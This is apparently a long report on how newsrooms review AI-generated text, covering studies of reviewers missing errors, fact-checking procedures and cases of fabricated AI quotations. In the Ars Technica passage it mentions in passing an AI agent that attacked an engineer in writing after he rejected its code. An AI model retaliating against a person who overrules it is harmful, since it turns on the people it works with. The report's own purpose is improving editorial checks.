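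Of the quiz makers Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed, NRK's had the most experience and used AI the least. NRK had added parties and questions to its quiz because it expected AI to speed up the work. But the quiz maker found errors in the output, some of them serious, and decided that correcting them took longer than doing the tasks himself. He then had to make the larger quiz mostly by hand.

Reisjå and Løvlie call this problem a Catch-22. Newsrooms depend on experienced journalists to catch AI's errors, but if AI takes over the routine work, younger journalists may never gain that experience. Interviews over ten months can't show whether this is happening, but they show that TV 2 gave a beginner a job that needed an expert reviewer, and that managers expected AI to make up for some of the missing expertise.

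Office workers also report spending a lot of time checking and fixing AI output. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees at large companies, in which rework consumed nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. In a survey by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, employees said that each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. These are self-reports about longer documents, so they can't be compared directly with a newspaper summary, but they fit the idea that checking is slow for someone who has to work out the right answer first.

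Some newsrooms deliberately separate reporting from review. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes an "AI rewrite specialist" at Cleveland.com, an American local news site, who has a chatbot turn reporters' material into articles and then fact-checks them. The site's editor hopes that reporters will spend more time gathering information and less time typing. The specialist can compare an article with the reporter's notes, but can't know what the reporter saw and didn't write down. A publisher with this arrangement could send each article back to the reporter for a final look, though that would take up some of the reporting time it hoped to gain.

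Having the original reporters review the text doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught either. In the McClatchy case described earlier, the journalists who had worked on a Sacramento Bee story about sexual assault allegations missed a sentence in the AI-written version that merged the experiences of different women. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that the extra work of checking machine-written copy may have contributed. Familiarity with the story may also have contributed, because people who know which woman said what can read an ambiguous sentence correctly without noticing the ambiguity.

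A reporter who knows the story well can still miss their own mistakes. If the Eastmere reporter misread the plaque at the pool, the 1974 in the summary will look right to them too. This is a reason to keep a second reader for risky texts, preferably one who didn't work on the story and has time to read it.

### What the reviewer does

"Check this before it goes out" is a poor instruction, because it leaves each person to decide what checking means. The following procedure suits a short text with a written source:

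1. Put the source beside the draft on the same screen. If a checker has found the passage that supports a claim, display the passage without requiring a click. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute how easy it is not to open the snippets that accompany a citation.
2. Read the source first, unless you wrote it, and note the points that the draft must contain. For the Eastmere article, these are the vote to close the pool, the possible buyer and the cracks in the roof. Someone who starts with the draft is less likely to notice what is missing.
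3. Find every name, number, date and quotation in the source and tick it off. Check who said it and how firmly as well as whether it matches. The £2 million in the Eastmere draft matches the article but has the wrong speaker and sounds too certain.
4. Reread the words that connect facts, such as "after", "because" and "despite", and any sentence that attributes the same view to two people. Each fact may be right while the connection is wrong.
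5. Compare the draft with the list from step 2, and approve, correct or reject it.

Software can highlight the items for step 3 and block approval until someone has ticked each one. This removes the choice that caused trouble at TV 2, where the intern looked further only when something seemed wrong. A careless reviewer can still tick every box without looking, so the second reading of a random sample is still necessary.

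The procedure can be much shorter for VG's "Buddy Reader", which suggests simpler wording and explains difficult terms. VG (2026) says that a journalist reviews every suggestion before using it, and that the explanations of complex words especially need checking. The tool handles about 400 queries a week. The journalist asked for the help and knows the story, so checking mostly means comparing two versions of the same passage. An explanation needs more care because it adds a statement that wasn't in the draft.

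Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft and an easy way to do it. At Bergens Tidende, a reporter who rejects a short version may have to spend three to five minutes writing another, which is a reason to approve a mediocre one near a deadline. If the page can show the article's opening lines instead, the reviewer can reject a draft without writing a replacement. Publishers should also be careful about judging reviewers by the number of drafts they approve, because reviewers can raise that number most quickly by reading less.

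A second person who reviews the draft should say whether they used AI to do so. The Dagbladet journalist who made the newspaper's election quiz used two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers disagreed. A colleague then checked the quiz, but the journalist didn't know whether the colleague had also used AI. Without that information, a newsroom can count two checks when both relied on the model that generated the draft.

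One named person should be responsible for each text, even if several people read it. When a reporter and an editor both check a summary, each may rely on the other, so it helps that Bergens Tidende makes the reporter responsible for the first check. The system should record the person's name, the time spent and what they changed. These records would also replace estimates like "one in ten" with a count.

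The name on a published text has to belong to someone who read the draft. Tobitt reports that Cleveland.com published a story under a reporter's byline while she was on her honeymoon. She said she hadn't written or reviewed any of it. The site said it had added her byline in error and replaced it with "Express Desk". According to the desk's biography, which doesn't name the staff, they review and edit its AI-assisted content. A publishing system can prevent such mistakes by filling in the reviewer's name only when that person logs in and approves the text.

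## Errors that human reviewers miss

A person can read, edit and approve a draft without noticing that it is wrong. In the experiment closest to newsroom review, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 2025). Four of the replies contained a serious error, and most of the physicians missed each one.

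### Physicians reviewing drafted replies

One of the faulty replies misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI-generated responses. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. Only five physicians flagged the diabetic emergency, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, so 15 missed it. Given the average, about 13 must have missed each of the other three.

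Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft changed something else and left the error in. A publisher therefore can't assume that a reviewer who edited a draft also checked it.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they were trustworthy, 80% said they reduced mental workload, and 75% considered them safe to use. Only 70% agreed that the drafts were accurate, so at least four physicians called them trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate.

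The experiment was small, so its result of 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate between 41% and 85%. It was also a simulation, and physicians may be more careful when a real patient is waiting. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the AI's drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

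Private medical replies also differ from published text in how they can be checked. An editor can at least compare a summary with the original article, but a physician has to judge whether the advice in a reply is right, and nothing in the patient's message would show that vaccination guidance is outdated.

### Tests with journalists and news articles

Wang, Lua and colleagues studied journalists who used an AI tool to turn web articles into scripts for short videos (*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, 2025). Two professional television journalists made three videos each. A researcher acting as their editor found six errors serious enough to require reshooting the whole video. Four came from the AI, and the journalists had filmed them without noticing.

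Two of those four errors were pointless dialogue, one was a lack of facts, and one was excessive length. None was a false statement. In a longer part of the study, five students made 26 videos, and 11 of the 15 major errors came from the AI. The most common was a tone so positive that the news sounded like advertising.

"Four of six" shows where the remaining errors came from, but it is not a miss rate. The journalists said they had rewritten about half of the AI's scripts, and there is no count of the errors they removed in doing so. Still, they can't have just skimmed the text, because they had to speak the lines on camera. One of them used the phrase "training railings" and told the editor, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

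In a larger experiment that tested factual errors directly, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public judge AI answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had told a model to write. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw only an AI explanation of the answer.

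The averages for each group make it possible to work out how many wrong answers people accepted. In the explanation group, people accepted 86.5% of all answers and judged 80.8% correctly. Both figures include the right answers that people accepted, so the difference, 5.7 points, is the wrong answers they accepted minus the wrong ones they rejected. Those two add up to 30 points, so people accepted about 18 of the 30, or 60%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

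| Evidence shown | Average time per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

People in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so their confidence gave no warning that the explanations were misleading them.

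A professional editor might do better than these participants, who were paid by the hour and had no stake in the result. But the researchers excluded people who had hardly opened the evidence, and a newsroom can't exclude its careless reviewers. The explanations also came from a small model told to justify each answer. A checker told to look for faults might mislead people less.

Reviewers did much better in a test at a large company. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 employees edit AI-drafted answers to questions about topics such as parental leave and travel rules. Half of the drafts were hallucinated. The employees used text from 92% of the sound drafts but only 13% of the hallucinated ones.

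The reviewers worked under favourable conditions. Each source was only about 555 words long and appeared beside the draft, and the instructions warned that the AI might be wrong. The drafts were short and came from older models. Even so, recognising a bad draft didn't always lead to a good answer. The finished answers averaged 4.3 out of six for quality when the draft was hallucinated and 5.8 when it was sound.

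### Why review worked for dictated medical notes

The strongest evidence for human review comes from notes that doctors dictate to speech-recognition software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which compared 217 notes with the original recordings.

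Professional transcriptionists first edited the software's text, which reduced the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%. The physicians who had dictated the notes then reviewed and signed them, which reduced the share to 7.8%.

The transcriptionists' editing reduced the number of significant errors from 468 to 41, or by 91%. The physicians' review then reduced it to 21, removing only about half of what was left. That share is higher than the one third that physicians caught in the messaging experiment, but much closer to it than to the transcriptionists' 91%. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with question marks and a blank, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks, so some of the physicians evidently hadn't read their notes closely.

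The two groups had very different jobs. The transcriptionists were paid to compare the text with a recording, and the average note had 38 errors of all kinds when it reached them. It had two when it reached the physicians, who were presumably relying on memory, often a day or more after dictating, and had patients to see. A news editor who compares a summary with the article line by line is working like the transcriptionists, while one who reads only the summary is in much the same position as the physicians.

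### Causes and the evidence for them

The rarity of errors is the explanation Biro and colleagues suggest. Most of their drafts were sound, so the physicians may have relaxed. The results of these studies fit the idea fairly well:

| Reviewers | Texts with an error | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists editing dictated notes | 64% | 9% of errors |
| Employees editing drafted answers | 50% | 13% of bad drafts |
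| Members of the public with the full article | 30% | 26% of wrong answers |
| Physicians editing drafted replies | 22% | 67% of errors |
| Physicians signing dictated notes | 15% | 51% of errors |

For the dictated notes, the table counts only clinically significant errors. The pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differed in their reviewers, texts and errors, and none varied only the error rate. The error rates in these studies are also much higher than in some newsrooms. At Bergens Tidende, where hallucinations "almost never" occur, a reporter could go for months without seeing one.

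If rarity does make reviewers less careful, better models will reduce published errors less than expected. Suppose the share of a publisher's drafts that contain errors falls from 30% to 5%. If reviewers still missed 26% of those drafts, the share of drafts published with errors would fall from 7.8% to 1.3%. If they began missing 67%, it would fall only to about 3.4%.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, is hard to demonstrate. In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed errors in AI drafts, but they might have missed the same errors in a coworker's drafts. Testing this would require giving some reviewers the same drafts with a person's name on them. The best evidence for automation bias is the experiment with the science articles, in which people accepted far more wrong answers when an AI explanation replaced the article.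 However, a confident explanation from a person might have had a similar effect.

Errors are harder to notice in fluent prose. Speech-recognition errors often look absurd, as when "driving a Camry" becomes "driving an Academy", but others read well, such as "the patient did agree with this recommendation" when the physician had said "disagreed". Zhou and colleagues' counts suggest that reviewers catch more of the absurd errors. After the physicians' review, nonsensical substitutions fell by 61%, from 31 to 12, while places with missing words fell by only 24% and those with extra words by 18%. Many of those missing or extra words would have left a readable sentence.

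Unlike the physicians, the transcriptionists removed errors with missing words about as often as nonsensical substitutions (about 94% and 95%), probably because they could hear what the text should have contained. Some of the missing words were trivial, and the physicians may have left them out on purpose, so the comparison probably exaggerates the physicians' difficulty. It still suggests that a reviewer who only reads the draft will mostly catch errors that look wrong.

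Omissions are especially hard to notice because the draft contains nothing to correct. O'Kane and colleagues make this point about AI-written medical notes, in which omissions outnumber hallucinations. AI systems also have trouble finding omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In the messaging experiment, physicians missed the diabetic emergency most often, and that error was also partly an omission. The reply gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses and did not mention the danger.

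The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Zhou and colleagues note that clinicians are under pressure to spend less time on documentation and often review their notes superficially, but the researchers didn't measure reading time. In the test with science articles, people who saw selected passages took about 13 seconds less per answer than those with the full article, and they accepted no more wrong answers. Reviewers may therefore be able to spend less time searching the source without missing more errors, but not less time comparing the text with it.

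How people spend their time also seems to matter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people summarise a 700-word science article in 15 minutes with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot gave them a summary containing 11 planted errors and defended the errors when challenged. People tended to keep fewer of the errors if they carefully scrolled through the task page at the start, and more if they pasted in long passages near the end. Both habits may simply reflect how careful a person is, so the result doesn't prove that reading the article first helps.

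### Remedies

A general warning is the easiest remedy to introduce but one of the least effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, cites a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and in one study helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A newsroom could, for example, give reviewers a list of its model's common errors, such as merging two speakers' views or dropping conditions, and update the list from its own corrections.

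The evidence for asking people to read the source first is mixed, though the practice is sensible. Ashktorab and colleagues showed some employees the source document before the draft. Others had to write their own answer first, or saw the source sentences that most resembled the draft. None of these changes significantly reduced the use of hallucinated text or improved the finished answers. However, the study had only 34 employees, and they already rejected most bad drafts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

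#### Highlighted claims

Highlighting draws a reviewer's attention to particular claims, which helps only if those are the claims that need checking. Results so far are discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which highlighting words with high model uncertainty sometimes made people rely less on wrong answers, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. In a test with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) used highlights to link an answer to supporting facts in the question. The highlights tended to make the students believe the answer was right.

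When uncertain passages are highlighted, a reviewer may also assume that someone has checked the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking such passages, warns of this. The danger is greatest for errors that a model makes consistently, because the method tends to leave them unmarked.

Highlighting suspected errors could make a review less effective. Suppose a reviewer who reads everything catches 74% of errors, as people with the full article did in the science test, and a checker highlights 68.5% of all errors. If the highlights lead the reviewer to read only those claims, the catch rate falls to about 51% (0.74 × 0.685), assuming that highlighting doesn't make errors easier to spot.

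It is probably safer to show the reviewer the relevant passage for every claim, without a verdict. In the science test, this was faster than providing the full article, and it led people to accept far fewer wrong answers than an AI explanation did, but also to reject more right ones. The full article seemed to work better for lists and summaries, although that difference was not statistically significant, so the reviewer should also be able to open the whole source.

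#### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 67% of errors, and their misses are independent, about 45% of errors (0.67²) will get past both. If each misses 26%, about 7% will. In practice, more errors will probably get past both reviewers, because reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

The second reader should therefore be someone likely to catch errors that the first would miss. In the video study, the editor saw problems that the journalists had filmed without noticing. In Litvak's test of AI systems, the best one found 71 of the 100 errors, but all of them together found 93. A publisher might pair the reporter with an editor who compares the text with the article. But even a varied group can miss the same errors, as all the systems did with the seven deletions.

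#### Shorter drafts

A shorter draft gives a reviewer less to compare with the source, and Irons and colleagues found that people judged short, single-fact answers more accurately than lists and summaries. But the lists and summaries were also more complicated, so length may not explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a signed note and its errors per 100 words, which suggests that the physicians' attention didn't fade noticeably over longer notes.

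Shortening a draft leaves more out, and omissions are among the hardest errors to catch. Splitting a long text into sections for review may be better than cutting it, provided somebody also reads the whole text.

#### Planted test errors

A publisher can insert drafts with known errors into the review queue and see how many its reviewers catch. If 2% of ordinary drafts are wrong and one in 20 drafts in the queue is a test, about 7% of the drafts reviewers see will contain errors. If people become inattentive because errors are rare, the higher rate should help, but this is based on the loose pattern across studies described above, not on a trial with editors.

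The case for using tests to measure how well reviewers catch errors is much stronger. Without tests, a publisher whose drafts contain few errors has to reread a great many approved drafts to learn how many errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 test errors, their catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 68% and 89%. The tests should reuse real errors from earlier drafts, including omissions, because invented errors, like those in HaluEval, may be easier to spot.

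The publishing system has to block every test draft from release, whatever the reviewer decides. It should also immediately show reviewers what they missed. In the video study, both professionals improved quickly once an editor had pointed out the AI's faults, and neither professional's third video needed changes. The publisher should also track the good drafts that reviewers reject, since reviewers who expect a test may become too suspicious.

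## Fact-checking quotations, names and outside facts

A reviewer who compares every word of a draft with its source can still approve a false statement, because the source may be wrong. Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, describes a story she edited for The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, that misstated the size of a new protected area because the figure in the official press release was wrong. A model summarising that press release would have copied the figure, and a reviewer comparing the summary with the release would have approved it.

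A source can also go out of date. If Eastmere council finds a buyer for its pool a week after the article appears, a summary written a month later may still report that the pool will close in June. When a draft has no source, there is nothing to compare it with. A model asked for a list of summer books can invent the books, the experts who discuss them and what those experts say. Only outside evidence, such as a library catalogue, a recording or a phone call, will expose these errors.

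### The procedure

The same steps work for AI-written drafts and for drafts by people who used AI in their research.

1. Mark every checkable item, including names, job titles, dates, figures, quotations and cited works. Mark the ones that look right too, since a reviewer's sense of what looks right is a poor guide.
2. Go to the original recording or document. For a quotation, this means the video, the audio or the person's own text, and not another article that repeats it. An automatic transcript can help to find the right minute of an interview, but somebody then has to listen and write down the words, as Cyca describes journalists doing.
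3. Confirm that each cited work exists, and then that it contains what the draft attributes to it. These are separate checks, because a real book can come with an invented quotation.
4. Call or write to the people quoted, using contact details found independently of the writer. When the editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, challenged freelancers they suspected of using AI, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for their interviewees, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*.
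5. Record the evidence beside each item: the link, page number or time in the recording, and who checked it and when. An item with nothing beside it is not ready to publish.

A photograph of the Dock Road pool's plaque would show whether the reporter misread the opening date, and a newspaper from the week of the opening would show whether the plaque is right. If the plaque and the newspaper disagree and nobody can tell which is correct, the summary can leave the date out.

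Finding the same statement on several websites isn't enough to verify it. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes an AI-assisted story in The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, that contained an invented quotation attributed to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Aggregators copied the story, search engines indexed it, and versions of the quotation began to appear in chatbots' answers. Anyone who then searched for the quotation could have found several apparent confirmations that all came from one article.

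### Books that did not exist

On Sunday, 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times ran a supplement called "Heat Index" that included a summer reading list of 15 books. CBS News found that the last five were real. The other ten were made-up titles attributed to real authors. A freelancer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a syndicate that supplies newspapers with comics and other features, without telling the company.

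Looking up the titles would have exposed the problem within minutes, while checking only the authors' names would have found nothing wrong. Ten of the 15 titles were invented, so checking two at random would have turned up at least one fake about 90% of the time (1 − 5/15 × 4/14).

The supplement also quoted Jennifer Campos, supposedly a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, from a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. According to a report quoted in Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (2025), a search of the journal found no such author. The only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a student who had graduated and worked in advertising. Finding a person with the right name is weak evidence that a quoted source is real, so the fact-checker also has to confirm the person's job and the cited work.

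Nobody at the newspaper made these checks. Victor Lim, an executive at the company that owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that the company had never reviewed the supplements it bought from King Features, because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The Philadelphia Inquirer, which distributed the same supplement, reported that its newsroom had no part in editing it either (The Inquirer, 2025). The Sun-Times afterwards decided that content it buys must meet its own standards. To enforce such a rule, a publisher could require suppliers to deliver the record of evidence with the text, and look up a few items itself.

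### Summaries printed as quotations

The New York Times and the technology site Ars Technica both published AI paraphrases as quotations. In each case a journalist wrote the article, and the false quotations came from the research.

The Times reporter used an AI tool to find Pierre Poilievre's most recent public remarks. A spokesperson for the newspaper told Cyca that the tool supplied links to a video of a speech and what appeared to be transcribed quotations from it. The article, published in April 2026, said Poilievre had called members of his party who joined the Liberals "turncoats" and demanded that they resign. He had not said this. The tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a transcript.

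The reporter already had the link to the video and would have caught the error by watching it. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors wrote that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy" of the tool's output. The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats". The first version had dated the remark to March, so checking the date against the recording might also have revealed the problem.

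The day after publication, a reader looked through Poilievre's March speeches, couldn't find the words, and asked the reporter on the social network Bluesky where they came from. The Times didn't correct the article until 1 May, more than two weeks later, and explained that the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards was co-writing a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had attacked in writing after he rejected its code. According to Edwards's account on Bluesky, which Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him find out why. Somewhere in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into the article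 in quotation marks.

Ars published the story on 13 February 2026. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words, and two days later the site replaced the story with an editor's note, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In the note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Calling Shambaugh before publication would almost certainly have exposed them, since he recognised them as false when he read them. So would comparing them with his actual words. A program can do this by exact matching if it has the original text and not the chatbot's version.

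The article had two bylines, but Edwards said his co-author had no role in the error, so a second byline does not show that a second person checked the quotations.

In a reporter's notes, a paraphrase in quotation marks looks just like a real quotation. A newsroom can reduce the risk of confusing them by keeping AI output in a separate file and requiring people to copy any quotation in a draft from the original source. People will still sometimes skip this rule because of illness or deadlines, so a second person needs to be able to see where each quotation came from.

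### A book with 26 unsound quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he says that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. It still contained 26 faulty quotations. According to the notes to a later interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), about 20 quotations were fabricated and about 30 people had worked on the book. The quotation counts may differ because some of the 26 were genuine but attributed to the wrong source.

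The New York Times found more than half a dozen of the errors by asking the people quoted. Its report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds:

| Person quoted | What was wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She never said it | Look for the original, or ask her |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations were not in the book cited | Search the book |
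| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | The words were real, but came from a radio interview and not the book cited | Search the book |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part was accurate, but he did not recognise the wording of the second | Compare the whole quotation with the original |

McIntyre's reply shows why a phone call can't replace checking the original document. He told the Times that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were consistent with his work, so he might well have confirmed the passage to a fact-checker who phoned him and summarised it. He also qualified his denial, saying that "to my knowledge" he had never used the disputed phrase, because people don't remember everything they have said or written.

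Rosenbaum explains that the early hallucinations, such as dead links, false DOI numbers (the permanent identifiers of academic papers) and quotations with no source, were easy to catch, but the ones that survived read well. By his account, AI also altered some quotations while he was editing the book. If so, a quotation could have been correct in the first editorial round and wrong by the fifth. Quotations therefore need checking after the last edit, unless the publisher locks them once they are confirmed.

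The editors did challenge citations, but 4,000 tracked changes are no evidence that anyone opened all the sources. Checking a fairly small sample would probably have revealed the problem. Suppose the book had 400 quotations, about the number of its citations. A random sample of 45 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of the 26 bad ones. At five minutes each, checking the sample would have taken less than four hours, and checking the rest about 30 more. If the book had fewer quotations, the chance of finding a bad one would have been higher.

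A record of the evidence would also have helped. The first quotation the Times asked about was attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. The reporter asked whether Rosenbaum had a citation, and an editor could have asked the same thing before publication. Nobody outside the publisher can check an anonymous quotation, so the publisher should have the source's name and the recording or notes on file.

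Another experienced writer, the journalist Peter Vandermeersch, made the same mistake as Rosenbaum. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of 53 newsletter posts by Vandermeersch contained fabricated quotations. He had attributed some of them to eight people supposedly featured in one of the magazine's projects, but none of the eight appeared in it. Searching the project for their names would have shown that they were missing.

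### Separate fact-checkers, or the reporter and editor

Many magazines have people whose only job on a story is to check it. The writer gives the fact-checker an annotated draft with recordings, notes, documents and contact details, and the fact-checker goes through the draft line by line and contacts the people in it. Newspapers usually rely on the reporter to get the facts right and on editors to question anything doubtful, because a daily paper has too many stories and too little time for a separate fact-check. Book publishers mostly leave fact-checking to the author, who may hire a fact-checker.

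The standard handbook, Brooke Borel's *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking*, covers all of these settings. According to Chicago Reference, Borel drew on more than 200 writers, editors and fact-checkers from *The New Yorker*, *Popular Science* and elsewhere.

Newspaper practice is poorly suited to AI-generated quotations. The Poilievre quotation was fluent and had a speaker and a date, so an editor had little reason to question it. A separate fact-checker would have asked for the recording whether or not the words looked suspicious. The Times's AI policy required editors to review work produced with AI, but they can focus on the AI's contribution only if the reporter has marked it.

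The magazine system protects only the stories that go through it. In May 2025, Wired published a story by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, and later concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. Wired admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, though first-time contributors are generally supposed to get both, as Tobitt reports. A determined writer can also deceive a fact-checker. In the 1990s, Stephen Glass got invented stories past the fact-checkers at The New Republic, partly by forging his notes.

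Contacting quoted people independently is the best protection against forged notes. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local in Toronto, became suspicious of freelancer Victoria Goldiee after accepting her pitch. He contacted a doctor she claimed to have interviewed, who denied ever speaking to her. He then contacted people quoted in her earlier articles for other publications, and they denied it too. The Local caught the problem before publishing any of her work, but The Guardian and three other publications had to remove her articles.

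An email reply is weak evidence on its own, because the person answering may also be invented. In April 2025, Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, exposed fake and dubious experts whom British and American publishers had quoted. Many of them answered journalists' requests so quickly that they appeared to be using AI. To check an unfamiliar expert, a fact-checker can look up the employer's phone number and ask to be put through.

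A daily publisher can't fact-check everything the way a magazine does, but it could have a second person check every quotation, name and cited work that came through an AI tool, plus everything from new contributors and outside suppliers. That would have covered all four main cases here, provided the writers disclosed their use of AI or the text came from outside. The second person could check whether Poilievre says "turncoats" in a video without knowing much about Canadian politics.

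### Automated help

Software can do some of this work quickly, such as looking up book titles in a library catalogue, testing whether links and DOIs work, and searching a document for a quotation. Catalogue searches would have flagged the ten invented books, but a person would still have to check each title the search didn't find, since a catalogue may lack new or obscure books. A working link proves very little, and Harbinger's notes recommend clicking on every link that an AI supplies and confirming that the exact words are on the page.

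More ambitious systems search for evidence on each claim. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the software picks out claims worth checking, looks for earlier fact-checks of them, searches for evidence, judges each claim against that evidence and writes a short explanation.

Xie and Ni's system and RARR, both described earlier, search for evidence in this way. They produced only modest improvements, and a search result led RARR to replace a correct statement with a wrong one. Both systems also rewrote the text, so their results do not measure the effect of searching alone.

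Web searches have particular trouble with quotations. The evidence may be in an untranscribed video or behind a paywall, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a quotation is false, nor does a match prove that it is real, as the Jankowicz case shows. It is safer to use these systems to locate the likely original and have a person open it. The tool at the Times had already located the likely original.

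The study also tested whether AI could write up a finished fact-check as an article, another slow part of the job. Its system, QRAFT, received the claim, the verdict and the supporting documents, so it did not have to find evidence or determine what was true. One model planned the article, a second wrote it, and a third generated the kinds of questions an editor would ask and suggested changes. Each article cost about six cents.

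Professional fact-checkers compared QRAFT's articles on 12 claims about climate change with articles by two other AI systems and published articles by experts, without knowing the source of each. On a five-point scale for how publishable the articles were, QRAFT averaged 3.25 and the experts 4.83. GPT-4o-mini, given a single instruction and no planning or editing steps, scored 3.16, so those steps barely made QRAFT's articles more publishable.

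The fact-checkers said that a complete draft from QRAFT gave them ideas for structuring an article but did not save them much time. They would have to check every argument against the cited evidence, and they thought an AI draft needed closer scrutiny than a person's. Some of the faults they found would have taken real work to fix. One article stated how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels but didn't explain how this related to the claim that atmospheric carbon dioxide is natural. Others presented statements that were true only in a particular context as general facts.

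The drafts also contained some invented links. In a larger automatic test on 1,227 claims, 1.3% of the web addresses that QRAFT cited were not among the documents it had received, compared with 3.5% when the researchers removed the editing stage. If the errors are independent, an article with 20 links would have about a 23% chance of containing at least one such address even at the lower rate (1 − 0.987^20), so a fact-checker would have to open all 20.

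Twelve claims are too few for precise scores, and the models date from 2024. Current models would probably write clearer articles and invent fewer links, but that would not save much time as long as fact-checkers still have to verify the whole draft. The fact-checkers were more interested in a system they could direct at each stage, which would let them reject weak evidence before the model built an argument on it.

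## Publishing text that no editor has read

The chatbot on the website of Aftonbladet, a Swedish tabloid, handles around 50,000 questions a day. If a careful review takes four minutes, checking every answer in advance would require more than 400 people working eight hours a day. Readers would also have to wait, and most would presumably give up. Search answers, phone notifications and podcasts assembled for one listener present the same problem.

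A company that publishes text no editor has read can still run an automated checker on each item, but its staff can only work before the reader asks a question or after the reader has the answer. Before launch, they can restrict the sources the model uses, exclude risky subjects, make the system decline questions when it finds no good evidence, and test it on realistic requests. After launch, they can read a random sample of the published answers and switch the product off if they find too many errors. Sampling takes comparatively little time. One person can check 100 answers in just under seven hours, and doing this daily for a month covers 3,000 answers, enough to reveal an error rate as low as 0.1%.

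### The Washington Post's personalised podcasts

The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" on 10 December 2025 for registered users of its mobile app. Two AI hosts took turns summarising about four stories that the software chose for each listener. Listeners could pick the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the project took about six months, and the product team built an algorithm to score the podcast on factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging it was.

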